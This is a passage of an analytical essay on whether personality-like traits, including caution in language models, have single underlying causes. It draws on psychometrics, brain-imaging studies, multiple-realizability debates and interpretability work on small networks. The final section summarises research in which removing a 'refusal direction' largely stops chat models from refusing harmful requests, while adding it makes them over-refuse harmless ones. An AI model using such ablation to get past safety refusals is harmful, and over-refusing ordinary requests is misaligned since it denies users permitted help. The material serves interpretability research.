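Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s answer to item $j$, and $\eta_i$ is the person's level of extraversion, which nobody observes directly. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the item depends on extraversion, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else that affects the answer. If the answers and extraversion each have a standard deviation of 1, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are unrelated to extraversion and to one another, then the correlation between items $j$ and $k$ is $\lambda_j\lambda_k$. The model also implies that answers to different items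 are uncorrelated among people with exactly the same level of extraversion, because extraversion is the only common cause of those answers.

A *formative* model runs in the opposite direction. The trait is a weighted summary of the answers, possibly with a remainder $\zeta_i$:

$$\eta_i = \sum_j \gamma_j\,x_{ij} + \zeta_i$$

The standard example of a formative variable is socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood (*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003, also uses it). A pay rise increases someone's status, not the other way round. Borsboom (2006) pointed out that principal component analysis, a common statistical method, is also formative. If the Big Five are only principal components, they cannot cause people's questionnaire answers, because they are calculated from those answers.

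In a *network* model, the thoughts, feelings and behaviours cause one another. Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012) argued for this model in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*. On their account, answers about liking people and liking parties correlate because the two affect each other, not because both measure extraversion. A person who likes people goes to parties, meets more people there, and may come to like company even more. Extraversion is then the state into which the whole network settles, much as a flock is just birds flying together, with nothing further that makes them do so.

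The single-variable version of the cautious model fits the latent-variable picture well. The three-habit version fits the formative one, because the model's overall caution only summarises how careful it is about medicine, code and money. A network version would need habits that affect one another. For example, a model that had just written a medical warning might carry the same tone into an answer about code.

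### The same correlations from different causes

Correlations between answers often can't distinguish these models. Take three items, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1: liking people ($P$), going to parties ($G$) and talking to strangers ($S$). In the latent-variable version, extraversion causes all three, with a loading of 0.5 each:

$$P = 0.5\,\eta + \varepsilon_P, \qquad G = 0.5\,\eta + \varepsilon_G, \qquad S = 0.5\,\eta + \varepsilon_S$$

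Every pair of items then has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

In the network version there is no $\eta$. Liking people makes a person somewhat more likely to go to parties, and both make the person more likely to talk to strangers:

$$G = 0.25\,P + e_G, \qquad S = 0.2\,P + 0.2\,G + e_S$$

The terms $e_G$ and $e_S$ are unrelated to the variables that come before them. The correlation between liking people and going to parties is 0.25, which follows directly from the equation for $G$. Between liking people and talking to strangers it is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25, and between parties and strangers it is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.25. A psychologist with a million completed questionnaires would find the same three correlations whichever causal story was true, and in either case could add up the answers and use the total as a formative score.

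An experiment could tell them apart. The table shows what would happen if an experimenter changed one item by one standard deviation, for instance by paying people to go to parties.

| Change from outside | Latent-variable version | Network version |
|---|---|---|
| Parties up by 1 | no effect on the other items | strangers up by 0.2 |
| Liking people up by 1 | no effect on the other items | parties and strangers each up by 0.25 |

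In the latent-variable version, raising extraversion by 1 would raise each of the three items by 0.5, but the network version has no separate extraversion variable to raise.

With more items, a single-factor model does constrain the correlations, so data can fail to fit it. But a good fit still doesn't establish what produced the data. Borsboom and colleagues report that people's coin tosses, scored as answers to test items, fit a standard latent-variable model perfectly. They also cite a proof that a model with five continuous factors can produce the same correlations as a model that sorts people into six distinct types, so correlations alone can't show whether the Big Five are five continuous traits or six personality types.

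### Differences between people, and causes within a person

Borsboom and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a latent-variable model is committed to treating the latent variable as real. For example, a psychologist who says that John scored higher than Jane, but that the test might have ranked them wrongly, assumes that there is a true ranking.

They accept that differences in extraversion between people can cause differences in their answers, but deny that the standard model shows one person's extraversion causing that person's answers. A cause has to vary with its effect, and the model gives each person one fixed level of extraversion. For example, they argue that the model supports "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" only as a comparison between Einstein and less intelligent people, not as a statement about what went on in Einstein's head.

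Height affects reach in the same way within one person and between people. Platform shoes would help Einstein reach a high shelf, and a taller person could reach it without them. We know this because we can change a person's effective height and watch the result. Psychological traits may not work this way. Fast typists often make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a given typist who speeds up usually makes more. Advice to type faster, based only on the correlation across typists, would therefore usually lead them to make more mistakes.

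So a five-factor structure across a population does not imply that each person, measured day after day, would show the same five factors. Borsboom and colleagues cite work by Peter Molenaar showing that a model can fit a population without fitting most of its members. A study of differences between people, however often researchers repeat it, therefore cannot establish that extraversion has a causal role within a person, though the argument does not rule one out.

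Naftali Weinberger objected that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within individuals. In his reply, *What Is Causal About Individual Differences?* (2015), Borsboom credited Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions on which latent-variable models depend. Godman and Bellander argue in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology* that latent variables work well as categories for prediction but conflict with the common assumption that psychological categories describe individual persons.

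The network view also drew criticism. Wilt and colleagues (2012) agreed that psychologists should not treat a statistical factor as a thing, but objected that Cramer and colleagues had considered only genes as possible causes of traits and had overlooked theories that connect genes to behaviour through the nervous system. Hans Eysenck, for example, attributed extraversion to a low resting level of arousal in the cortex, which extraverts make up for by seeking stimulation. If something like this is true, liking people and liking parties do have a common cause. In their rejoinder, *Measurable Like Temperature or Mereological Like Flocking?*, Cramer and colleagues still argued that traits result from thoughts, feelings and behaviours affecting one another.

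### Looking for extraversion in brain scans

Brain imaging seemed to offer a way past the limits of questionnaires. If extraverts reliably differed from introverts in some part of the brain, that difference would at least be a candidate for a common cause. Early studies found differences, but in many different places. *Widespread Associations Between Trait Conscientiousness and Thickness of Brain Cortical Regions* surveys this work. It lists a positive association, from a study of 116 people, between extraversion and the volume of the right medial orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and another with the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. Most of the early samples had fewer than 100 people.

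Avinun, Israel and colleagues (2020), in *Little Evidence for Associations Between the Big Five Personality Traits*, used brain scans of 1,107 university students aged 18 to 22 who had filled in the 240-item questionnaire. They measured the thickness and surface area of 31 regions of the cortex and the volumes of eight other structures. Scans of the white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions, gave 24 more measures for 778 of the students. With four whole-brain measures, there were 98 in total, and testing each against five traits took 490 tests. About 25 of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

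The only association that survived was with conscientiousness, not extraversion. More conscientious students had a slightly smaller surface area in the superior temporal gyrus, a region involved in language. Conscientiousness explained 0.44% of the variation in that surface area, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.07. Avinun and colleagues advised caution even about this result, because earlier studies had not found it.

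Avinun and colleagues also tried to repeat 15 associations that Hyatt and colleagues had found in 1,104 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans. None reached significance, even without correction for the number of tests. One possible reason is that most people in that sample were twins or siblings, who share genes and upbringing, and Hyatt and colleagues had not allowed for this. Avinun and colleagues then tested narrower traits, called facets, such as gregariousness and assertiveness, and found no reliable association for any facet of extraversion.

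Chen and Canli (2022) found a similar result in *Nothing to See Here*, a review of 47 studies of extraversion and the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cells. Twenty of the studies reported associations with particular regions, but for a wide range of regions, some studies found more grey matter in extraverts and others found less. When Chen and Canli combined the 18 whole-brain studies that could be pooled, they found no region associated with extraversion, even at a lenient threshold.

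An earlier meta-analysis by Lai and colleagues had found several such regions. Chen and Canli suggest that the results differ partly because the two analyses included different studies, and partly because theirs used a newer version of the software with less biased estimates. The disagreement is a reason to be slightly less confident in the null result, though the large single studies also support it.

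### What psychologists concluded

Avinun and colleagues concluded that any direct links between the Big Five and brain structure are probably very small and will take very large samples to find. They compared this to genetics, where small studies of single genes repeatedly failed before huge samples began to show the combined influence of many genes on complex traits. They also noted that they had examined one brain region at a time and had not measured brain activity. They quoted the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, who expects a clear-cut match between personality models and biological processes to be "the exception rather than the rule".

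Chen and Canli went further and asked whether the Big Five relate meaningfully to brain structure at all. The Big Five emerged from studies of the words people use to describe one another, and words useful for describing people need not match divisions in the brain. They thought a trait as broad as extraversion might have no universal representation in the brain. But they also noted evidence to the contrary, including a study of 330 adults in which extraversion correlated with the behavioural approach system, a concept from a biological theory of how people respond to rewards.

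Neither group concluded that extraversion is not real. Chen and Canli describe the traits as stable predispositions found across ages and cultures, and connect them with depression, anxiety and substance use. In practice, psychologists treat the trait as established by behaviour, and its place in the brain as a separate, open question. This practice fits superficialism but does not prove it, because someone who thinks extraversion is a brain state can say that researchers have not found it yet.

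The scans are also weak evidence against a common cause. A difference in the activity or chemistry of some system might affect every kind of sociable behaviour without changing the thickness of the cortex. The scans make it unlikely that extraversion depends heavily on the size of any one region, but it could still have something like a common control point.

### What carries over to language models

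The human case supports describing a model as cautious based on a broad and lasting pattern of behaviour, even before anyone has found what produces it. A failed search for a "caution direction" would not refute the description, just as the brain scans did not refute extraversion. But the description would not explain why the model added a backup step to a particular script.

Borsboom and colleagues' argument also applies to models. Suppose researchers give fifty models the same tests and find that models that are careful about medicine also tend to be careful about code and money. They could extract a single caution factor from the scores. But the correlation might exist only because some companies train for carefulness in every subject and others in none, and each model could still have three unrelated habits.

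Superficialism is harder to apply to models because Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the surface. He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems have any, so he proposes the term "belief*" for a state with the right behavioural dispositions, whether or not it involves experience. "Caution*" could be defined the same way. Setting experience aside would matter a good deal for extraversion, since enjoying company is a large part of the trait, but less for caution, which people attribute mostly based on what someone does.

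The precedent is weakest where it depends on what people have in common. A psychologist can expect a new extravert who is talkative at parties to be talkative at a wedding too, because thousands of earlier cases support that prediction. All these people have the same kind of nervous system, and each grew up in one body with one memory, so what they learned in one setting affected how they behaved in the next. Temperament and hormones also affect a person both at work and at home. Such influences may unify a trait even if no scan can find it, and they make it reasonable to predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

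A language model may have nothing comparable. Its habits may have separate origins, as in the three-habit version, and a new prompt can change its manner mid-conversation. Researchers also cannot assume that a questionnaire designed for people works the same way on a model, because what the model says about risk may depend on a different direction from the one that affects its choices. Schwitzgebel requires the pattern to hold robustly across a wide variety of situations. Researchers have to test for this in a model, without the advance assurance that shared biology and experience give to some degree in people.

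Researchers do have better access to a model's insides than to a person's. A brain scan gives one thickness for a patch of cortex that contains millions of neurons, and nobody can adjust a student's gregariousness to see whether the student's assertiveness changes. In a language model, researchers can record every activation and run the equivalent of the party experiment as often as they like. If steering one behaviour repeatedly leaves another unchanged, researchers have direct evidence that the two have at least partly separate causes. Brain scans never provided that kind of evidence for extraversion.

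## Two networks that produce the same output from different internal structures

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of neural networks small enough for researchers to see everything they do and adjust any part of them. The two networks in each pair draw practically the same picture but have very different internal structures.

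Each network draws one picture, such as a skull, pixel by pixel. It receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, its distance from the centre and a constant, and computes the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The finished picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour, whereas nobody could write down everything a language model would say. Each neuron also computes one number per position, so researchers can display its activity as a picture and see how the skull forms layer by layer.

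One skull network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the software mutated and combined the networks behind them to make the next 15, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Nobody set the visitors a target, and they could continue from pictures that others had published.

For the other skull network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection) with random ones and trained it to copy the skull using gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. After 100,000 rounds, its image looked the same as the original.

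The two networks produce the almost symmetrical skull in different ways. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and the halves match only in the final output, after 12 layers. So the evolved network resembles the single-variable version of the cautious model, with one source for both halves, while the trained network is more like the three-habit version.

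### Changing one weight at a time

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied produced meaningless distortions, which nearly always broke the symmetry. The results were similar for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple swung the stem from side to side, but in the trained apple, weights that changed the size of the fruit also changed the stem. The published examples are the best from each network, and Kumar and colleagues also released the full set.

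A simpler drawing shows how this can happen. Suppose a network only has to draw two bright eyes on a line, at $x = -0.5$ and $x = 0.5$. Let $B(z)$ be a bump that equals 1 at $z = 0$ and falls to 0 by the time $z$ reaches 0.5 or −0.5. Two formulas will do the job:

$$f(x) = w\,B(|x| - 0.5), \qquad g(x) = a\,B(x - 0.5) + b\,B(x + 0.5)$$

With $w = a = b = 1$, they give the same brightness at every point. Doubling $w$ brightens both eyes, while doubling $a$ brightens only the right one. No value of $w$ can make the drawing lopsided, because $f$ depends on $x$ only through $|x|$. The evolved networks get a similar effect from neurons with a bell-shaped response, which is the same at $x$ and $-x$.

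Kumar and colleagues think the order in which features appeared explains much of the difference. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent instead trained the network to match the finished skull from the start. They do not attribute the difference to gradient descent alone, because Woolley and Stanley had earlier used Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm to copy fixed pictures and got more bloated networks than the originals.

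### Unified and fractured representations

Kumar and colleagues call the structure of the evolved networks a *unified factored representation*. It is unified because the network has one mechanism for each regularity and reuses it, and factored because independent features can vary separately. In a *fractured entangled representation*, separate parts of the network do the same job and also interfere with unrelated features. They compare this to badly maintained software, in which programmers have pasted slightly different copies of the same code into many files. Unity in this sense is close to having a common control point and does not require a single direction.

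They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce fractured representations in large models too, but there is much less evidence for this. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Separate procedures for the same task would explain these failures, but so would other causes, such as a strong tendency to produce grammatical sentences in the word task. A handful of trials on models that are now old are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

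GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with animals. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it might have acquired one general procedure for adding, or just a larger collection of separate ones. Either could produce better answers, so testing the hypothesis requires examining the model's internals. They cite researchers who did this and found that language models do arithmetic with collections of narrow rules, much like those in Othello-GPT. By contrast, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained to predict sequences with several independent sources of variation represented each source separately, even when they had ample room to represent every combination.

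### Two ways to add on a clock face

The skull networks were produced by very different processes. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a similar contrast between networks that differed much less. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, where counting starts again from 0 after 58, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Some of the networks had normal attention, while others had attention fixed to weight every token equally. Both kinds learned to place the numbers around circles, but they seemed to use the circles differently.

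On a 12-number circle, each step is 30 degrees. The method that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock adds angles. The number 11 is at 330 degrees and 3 is at 90, which makes 420, or 60 degrees after a full turn, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. Because the network stores coordinates instead of angles, it has to multiply them to do this:

$$\cos(A + B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

For 11 + 3 this gives 0.87 × 0 − (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees. Attention can perform the multiplication.

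The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. The number 11 is at (0.87, −0.5) and 3 is at (0, 1), so the midpoint is (0.43, 0.25), at an angle of 30 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 60 degrees, which is again the position of 2. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, at either 30 or 210 degrees, and doubling either angle leads to 60. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which its ordinary layers compute easily.

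The weakness of the Pizza method is that the midpoint may lie close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. If $\theta_n$ is the angle of the number $n$, the methods score a possible answer $c$ as follows:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\theta_{a+b-c} \qquad\qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{\theta_{a-b}}{2}\right|\cos\theta_{a+b-c}$$

| Sum | Clock score for the answer 2 | Pizza score for the answer 2 |
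|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, so the Pizza method can't distinguish their sum, 8, from the sum of 10 and 4. Real networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

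Both networks that Zhong and colleagues studied in detail answered every sum correctly when they used all their circles. When the researchers kept only three circles in each, the Clock network still answered every sum correctly, but the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart, as the formula predicts. The researchers could therefore predict which sums would fail after the change from the network's method, but not from its perfect accuracy on the original sums.

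### One kind with many realizers

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether such different systems can share a genuine property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam raised the question in 1967 against philosophers who held that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Octopuses have very different brains from ours but presumably feel pain, and perhaps a machine or an alien made of green slime could too. If so, pain can't be any one kind of brain state.

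In *Special Sciences* (1974), Fodor extended the argument to sciences such as economics. Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, paper or entries in a bank's computer, which share no interesting physical properties. Fodor concluded that money is a real kind because the laws of economics apply to it, whatever it is made of. By this reasoning, caution could be a real kind even if one cautious model has a single variable and another has three habits, provided that useful generalisations hold for both.

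Jaegwon Kim doubted in 1992 that findings about a property in one physical form would apply to its other forms. His example was jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade and they all happen to be jadeite. The results would not support any conclusion about nephrite. Philosophers say that such a property is not *projectible*, meaning that observing some samples gives no good reason to expect the same of others. Kim argued that if pain is physically realized in different ways in people and octopuses, it is like jade. Psychologists would then need separate sciences of human pain and octopus pain, each with its own laws.

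In a sequel, *Special sciences* (1997), Fodor replied that pain is not like jade. Jade is either jadeite or nephrite, and no third mineral could count. But the list of things that could realize pain is open, and Fodor thought that generalisations about pain hold across different realizers. He admitted that he could not explain why such regularities exist. In *Why is there anything except physics?*, which takes its title from Fodor's wording of this puzzle, Loewer (2009) argues that sciences like psychology are independent of physics only in how people come to know and explain things.

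Block, in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, defends a good part of Fodor's position. He observes that teacups think and talk in Disney films, but that the laws of nature limit how anyone could build a real one that does. Systems that do the same difficult job may therefore have more in common than the job itself. For instance, both adding networks represent numbers as points on circles, though nobody designed them to.

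The skull networks fit Kim's view better than Fodor's. A researcher who had studied only the evolved network might conclude that skull-drawing networks keep their symmetry when a weight changes, but that is false of the trained one. It is hard to find anything the two networks share beyond what follows from their drawing the same skull. A kind in Fodor's sense, though, should support further generalizations. If models that are careful about medicine, code and money by different means also turned out to be careful about wiring, caution would be such a kind. Researchers have to test this case by case, and are more likely to find one where separately fine-tuned models share internal structure.

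Even where Kim is right, his objection limits what people can infer from a property and does not make the property unreal. A jeweller who sells a nephrite bracelet as jade is telling the truth. Someone who calls the three-habit model cautious may also be right, although much of what researchers have learned from other cautious models will not apply to it.

### Which differences are relevant

The argument so far assumes that the realizers really are different. Polger and Shapiro's *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* warns that evidence for this is harder to find than most philosophers have thought. Nearly any two things differ somehow, so Polger and Shapiro accept a case as multiple realization only if the systems do the same thing in relevantly different ways, and the differences contribute to the function they share. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't meet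 this test, because both metals are rigid enough and both corkscrews remove the cork in the same way.

Two neural networks can easily differ in irrelevant ways. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not how the network works. Kumar and colleagues considered a subtler possibility, that the trained skull network has the same orderly features as the evolved one but spreads each over many neurons. They used a standard statistical method to look for better-organised combinations of neurons and found only slightly more order. They also varied the weights in random combinations, which should not favour any particular way of dividing up the features. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still lost its shape. So the difference between these networks appears to be relevant, because it lies in how they produce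 the picture.

The adding networks are a harder case. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number the groups agree on. The paper compares the two versions to a single search procedure running on different data structures.

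Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that trained networks use the Clock. They downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and found the same disc-shaped arrangement of activations in both, just after the attention step, where the methods should differ. Hundreds of newly trained networks of both types were also nearly indistinguishable on the measures they used. If they are right, the textbook example of two different algorithms is an example of one algorithm with variations.

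Polger and Shapiro analyse multiple realization in terms of the classifications that scientists use, which suggests that both descriptions could be useful. For someone studying how networks learn addition in general, the variations may matter as little as which metal a corkscrew is made of. But they matter to anyone who plans to remove some of the circles, because the two networks that Zhong and colleagues tested this way responded differently.

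### What equal behaviour predicts

Developers keep training their models after testing them, so they need to know whether two models that now behave alike will still do so afterwards. The drawing of two eyes shows that even identical behaviour on every possible input doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a developer trains a network a little more on one input $x'$, where its output is too low by an amount $e$. If $\theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots$ are the weights and $\eta$ is the size of the training step, a small step of gradient descent on half the squared error changes the output at any other input $x$ by roughly

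$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta\, e \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The sum measures how much the two inputs depend on the same weights. Suppose the developer wants the right eye twice as bright, so that $e = 1$, and uses a step of $\eta = 0.1$. In the formula with the single weight $w$, both eyes have a derivative of 1, so both brighten by 0.1. In the formula with separate weights, the derivatives are (1, 0) for the right eye and (0, 1) for the left. Their products add up to zero, so the left eye doesn't change. After this step, the two networks no longer produce the same picture.

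Neither structure is better in itself. Kumar and colleagues argue that unified networks should learn new things more easily, because what they learn in one place carries over to others, but mistakes would also carry over. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it by training the finished skull networks on something new.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, supply some of the missing evidence. They trained networks with an extra penalty for irregular activity. A second, smaller network tries to compress the activations of the main one and then reconstruct them, and the main network's total loss includes the reconstruction error:

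$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

With this penalty, gradient descent produced a butterfly network with visibly more regular neurons and almost the same output. Sheppard and colleagues then trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. With only weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, it solved nearly all its training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 steps to do as well on problems it had not seen. Adding the penalty cut the steps needed by a factor of about 12 in a comparison of typical runs. This is good evidence that encouraging regular structure helps a network generalise, at least on this task. Sheppard and colleagues leave language models to future work.

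The run without the penalty also shows that a test on familiar problems may reveal little. The network would have scored nearly full marks on the practice problems at both step 1,000 and step 79,000, even though it failed almost every new problem at step 1,000.

Equal behaviour in tests better predicts equal behaviour later when the tests resemble the later conditions. Developers who want to know how two cautious models will respond to further training can train copies of both on the same small set of examples and compare them again. They can also compare the models after changing their activations, or on an unfamiliar subject. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that representations can be equivalent on observed data and still disagree under intervention. The prediction is also more reliable if the models have the same design and similar training, because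 they are then more likely to share the structure that the next change will affect.

A related objection applies to describing AI systems by their beliefs, as Chalmers has proposed. He suggests that a system that believes $p$ arguably also has the dispositional belief "$p$ or $q$", for any $q$. Suppose two household robots both believe that the spare key is in the kitchen, and both say yes when asked whether it is in the kitchen or the garage. One robot infers this from its belief about the kitchen. The other has a separate record, from a note the owner left, that the key is in one of those two places. If the owner then says the key isn't in the kitchen, the robot with the separate record should go to the garage, while the other has lost its only reason for its answer and doesn't know where to look. The objection is that a list of beliefs that treats the robots alike omits the information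 needed to predict this difference.

Schwitzgebel could answer that the robots never had all the same dispositions, because his account includes dispositions to move from one thought to another. That seems right, so the objection counts more against short descriptions of what a system believes than against dispositional accounts of belief. But he could not give the same answer about the two skull networks. Changing a weight alters the network itself, so how the picture would look after the change is not part of the network's present disposition to draw a skull.

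## Refusal, where many directions have one effect

Kumar and colleagues checked their skull networks weight by weight. Nobody can do that with a large language model, so researchers look for directions and test them by steering and ablation. They have studied refusal this way. Chat models decline requests for very different reasons. They won't explain how to make a weapon, they can't describe a photo that the user forgot to attach, and they sometimes turn down a harmless question because it contains an alarming word. These are all refusals, but it is not obvious that one mechanism produces them.

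### From one direction to cones

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that affected refusal. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones too. When asked for three benefits of yoga, one model with the direction added declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

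A year later, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many more directions with the same effect. Instead of subtracting averages, they used gradient descent to search for directions that changed refusal and little else. In every model they tested, they found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone with $N$ dimensions contains every combination

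$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

except zero, where the $b_i$ are at right angles to one another. In two dimensions this is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. The multipliers can't be negative, because subtracting a refusal direction makes refusal less likely.

A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose the model refuses whenever a later stage computes a high enough score $x \cdot w$, with $w$ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding 10 units along (1, 0) raises the score by 6, and adding 10 units along (0, 1) raises it by 8. Every direction between these two also raises the score, although the later stage uses only $w$. A strong enough push along any direction less than 90 degrees from $w$ will cause refusals.

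Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test. They call two directions *representationally independent* if removing either one does not change how strongly the model's activations express the other in any of the layers they check. Directions at right angles did not necessarily pass. They still found several directions per model that came close to passing, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them affected refusal progressively more. They concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. This may be too strong, since they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, a limitation they acknowledge. Their test also measures only how strongly the activations express each direction, so two directions could pass even if a later stage of the model responds to both.

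### Eleven kinds of refusal

The single direction came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Joad and colleagues asked whether it also accounts for refusals unrelated to harm. They assembled 11 sets of prompts from four public benchmarks. Six sets cover safety and policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two involve things a model can't do, such as listening to a recording or having a personal history. Two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last comes from a benchmark for over-refusal, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe, such as how to annihilate bed bugs.

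For each set, they calculated a difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They published the cosine similarities between these directions for Gemma, which are typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes are nearly the same (0.92). The directions for incomplete requests and the over-refusal set are almost at right angles (−0.06).

A cosine of 0.5 would normally indicate a good deal in common, but here it may not. Ten of the 11 directions subtract the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose that two kinds of refusal have nothing in common, so that their averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the harmless average $b$ are all at right angles and equally long. Then

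$$\cos(m_1 - b,\; m_2 - b) = \frac{b \cdot b}{2\,(b \cdot b)} = 0.5$$

because both differences contain $-b$. So the typical similarity in Gemma is about what the shared baseline could produce on its own. This makes it even less likely that all refusals lie along one direction, and it means that evidence for a common component has to come from somewhere else.

The directions do form sensible groups. A clustering algorithm put the six safety and policy sets together with the over-refusal set, and the sets about inability and unclear requests in another group. The source benchmarks do not explain this grouping, because five of the sets came from one benchmark, CoCoNot, and its safety set joined the other safety sets instead of the other four CoCoNot sets. Subject matter does not explain it either, since all 11 sets include prompts about politics and law, for example.

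These differences seemed to disappear when Joad and colleagues steered the models. They tested every direction on the same 200 prompts, half of them harmful. At a steering strength of 100, Gemma refused at least 98% of the harmful prompts and at least 88% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. The table gives the results for six of the directions.

| Direction added in Gemma | Cosine with general safety direction | Harmless prompts refused at strength 30 | At 60 | At 100 | Most common reason given |
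|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 59% | 99% | 100% | harm |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 66% | 100% | 100% | harm |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 82% | 100% | 100% | harm |
| Unsupported requests | 0.30 | 38% | 69% | 96% | inability |
| Treating the model as human | 0.23 | 38% | 66% | 97% | inability |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 38% | 47% | 88% | unclear request |

There was an exception in another model, Qwen, which refused only about half of the prompts of each kind when steered along its direction for incomplete requests.

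### How a model refuses

The last column of the table shows that the choice of direction still affects the model's stated reasons for refusing at high strength. Joad and colleagues asked the steered Gemma model how to steal money from an old lady. With the direction for treating the model as human, it replied that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it didn't understand the question, and with the direction for professional advice, it added that it was not a lawyer. The effect was weaker in Llama, which still cited harm in about half of its replies when steered along the direction for treating the model as human.

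They also checked whether the reasons for refusing just followed the topics of the prompts. A language model rewrote the safety prompts to keep their topics but invite refusals based on inability. Steering with a direction built from the rewritten prompts raised the number of such refusals from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites the other way, towards safety, had smaller effects, and two others had none. So the directions carry some information about the reason for refusing that is separate from the topic.

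Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain how different directions can have such similar effects. For each set of prompts, they selected the ten latents most associated with refusal and steered with the average of their directions. This again raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, while randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects. Some of the selected latents recur across the sets, such as one that seems to respond to requests for illicit content. Others appear in only one or a few sets, such as a latent for requests to transcribe audio. Joad and colleagues conclude that a shared core of latents underlies refusal in general, and a longer tail of latents shapes how the model refuses.

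Refusal directions can combine the same latents and still differ. For example, if one direction combines two latents at right angles in the proportions 3 to 1 and another combines them in the proportions 1 to 3, the cosine similarity between the directions is (3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6.

The size of the shared core is hard to determine. Joad and colleagues also compared the top 1,000 latents for each set, and report that 893 latents at Gemma's layer 20 are on all 11 lists. That can't be right, because their own table shows two lists at that layer with only 767 latents in common. Even 767 may be misleading. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, used an autoencoder of the same kind and size for that layer, and only about 91 of its roughly 16,000 latents are active at a time. A list of 1,000 may therefore include many latents that hardly ever activate on either kind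 of prompt, and these could fill the same places on every list. The latents' labels are also uncertain. One latent appeared to stand for missing attachments when the labelling model was given prompts of all kinds, and for malware when it was given only prompts about crime.

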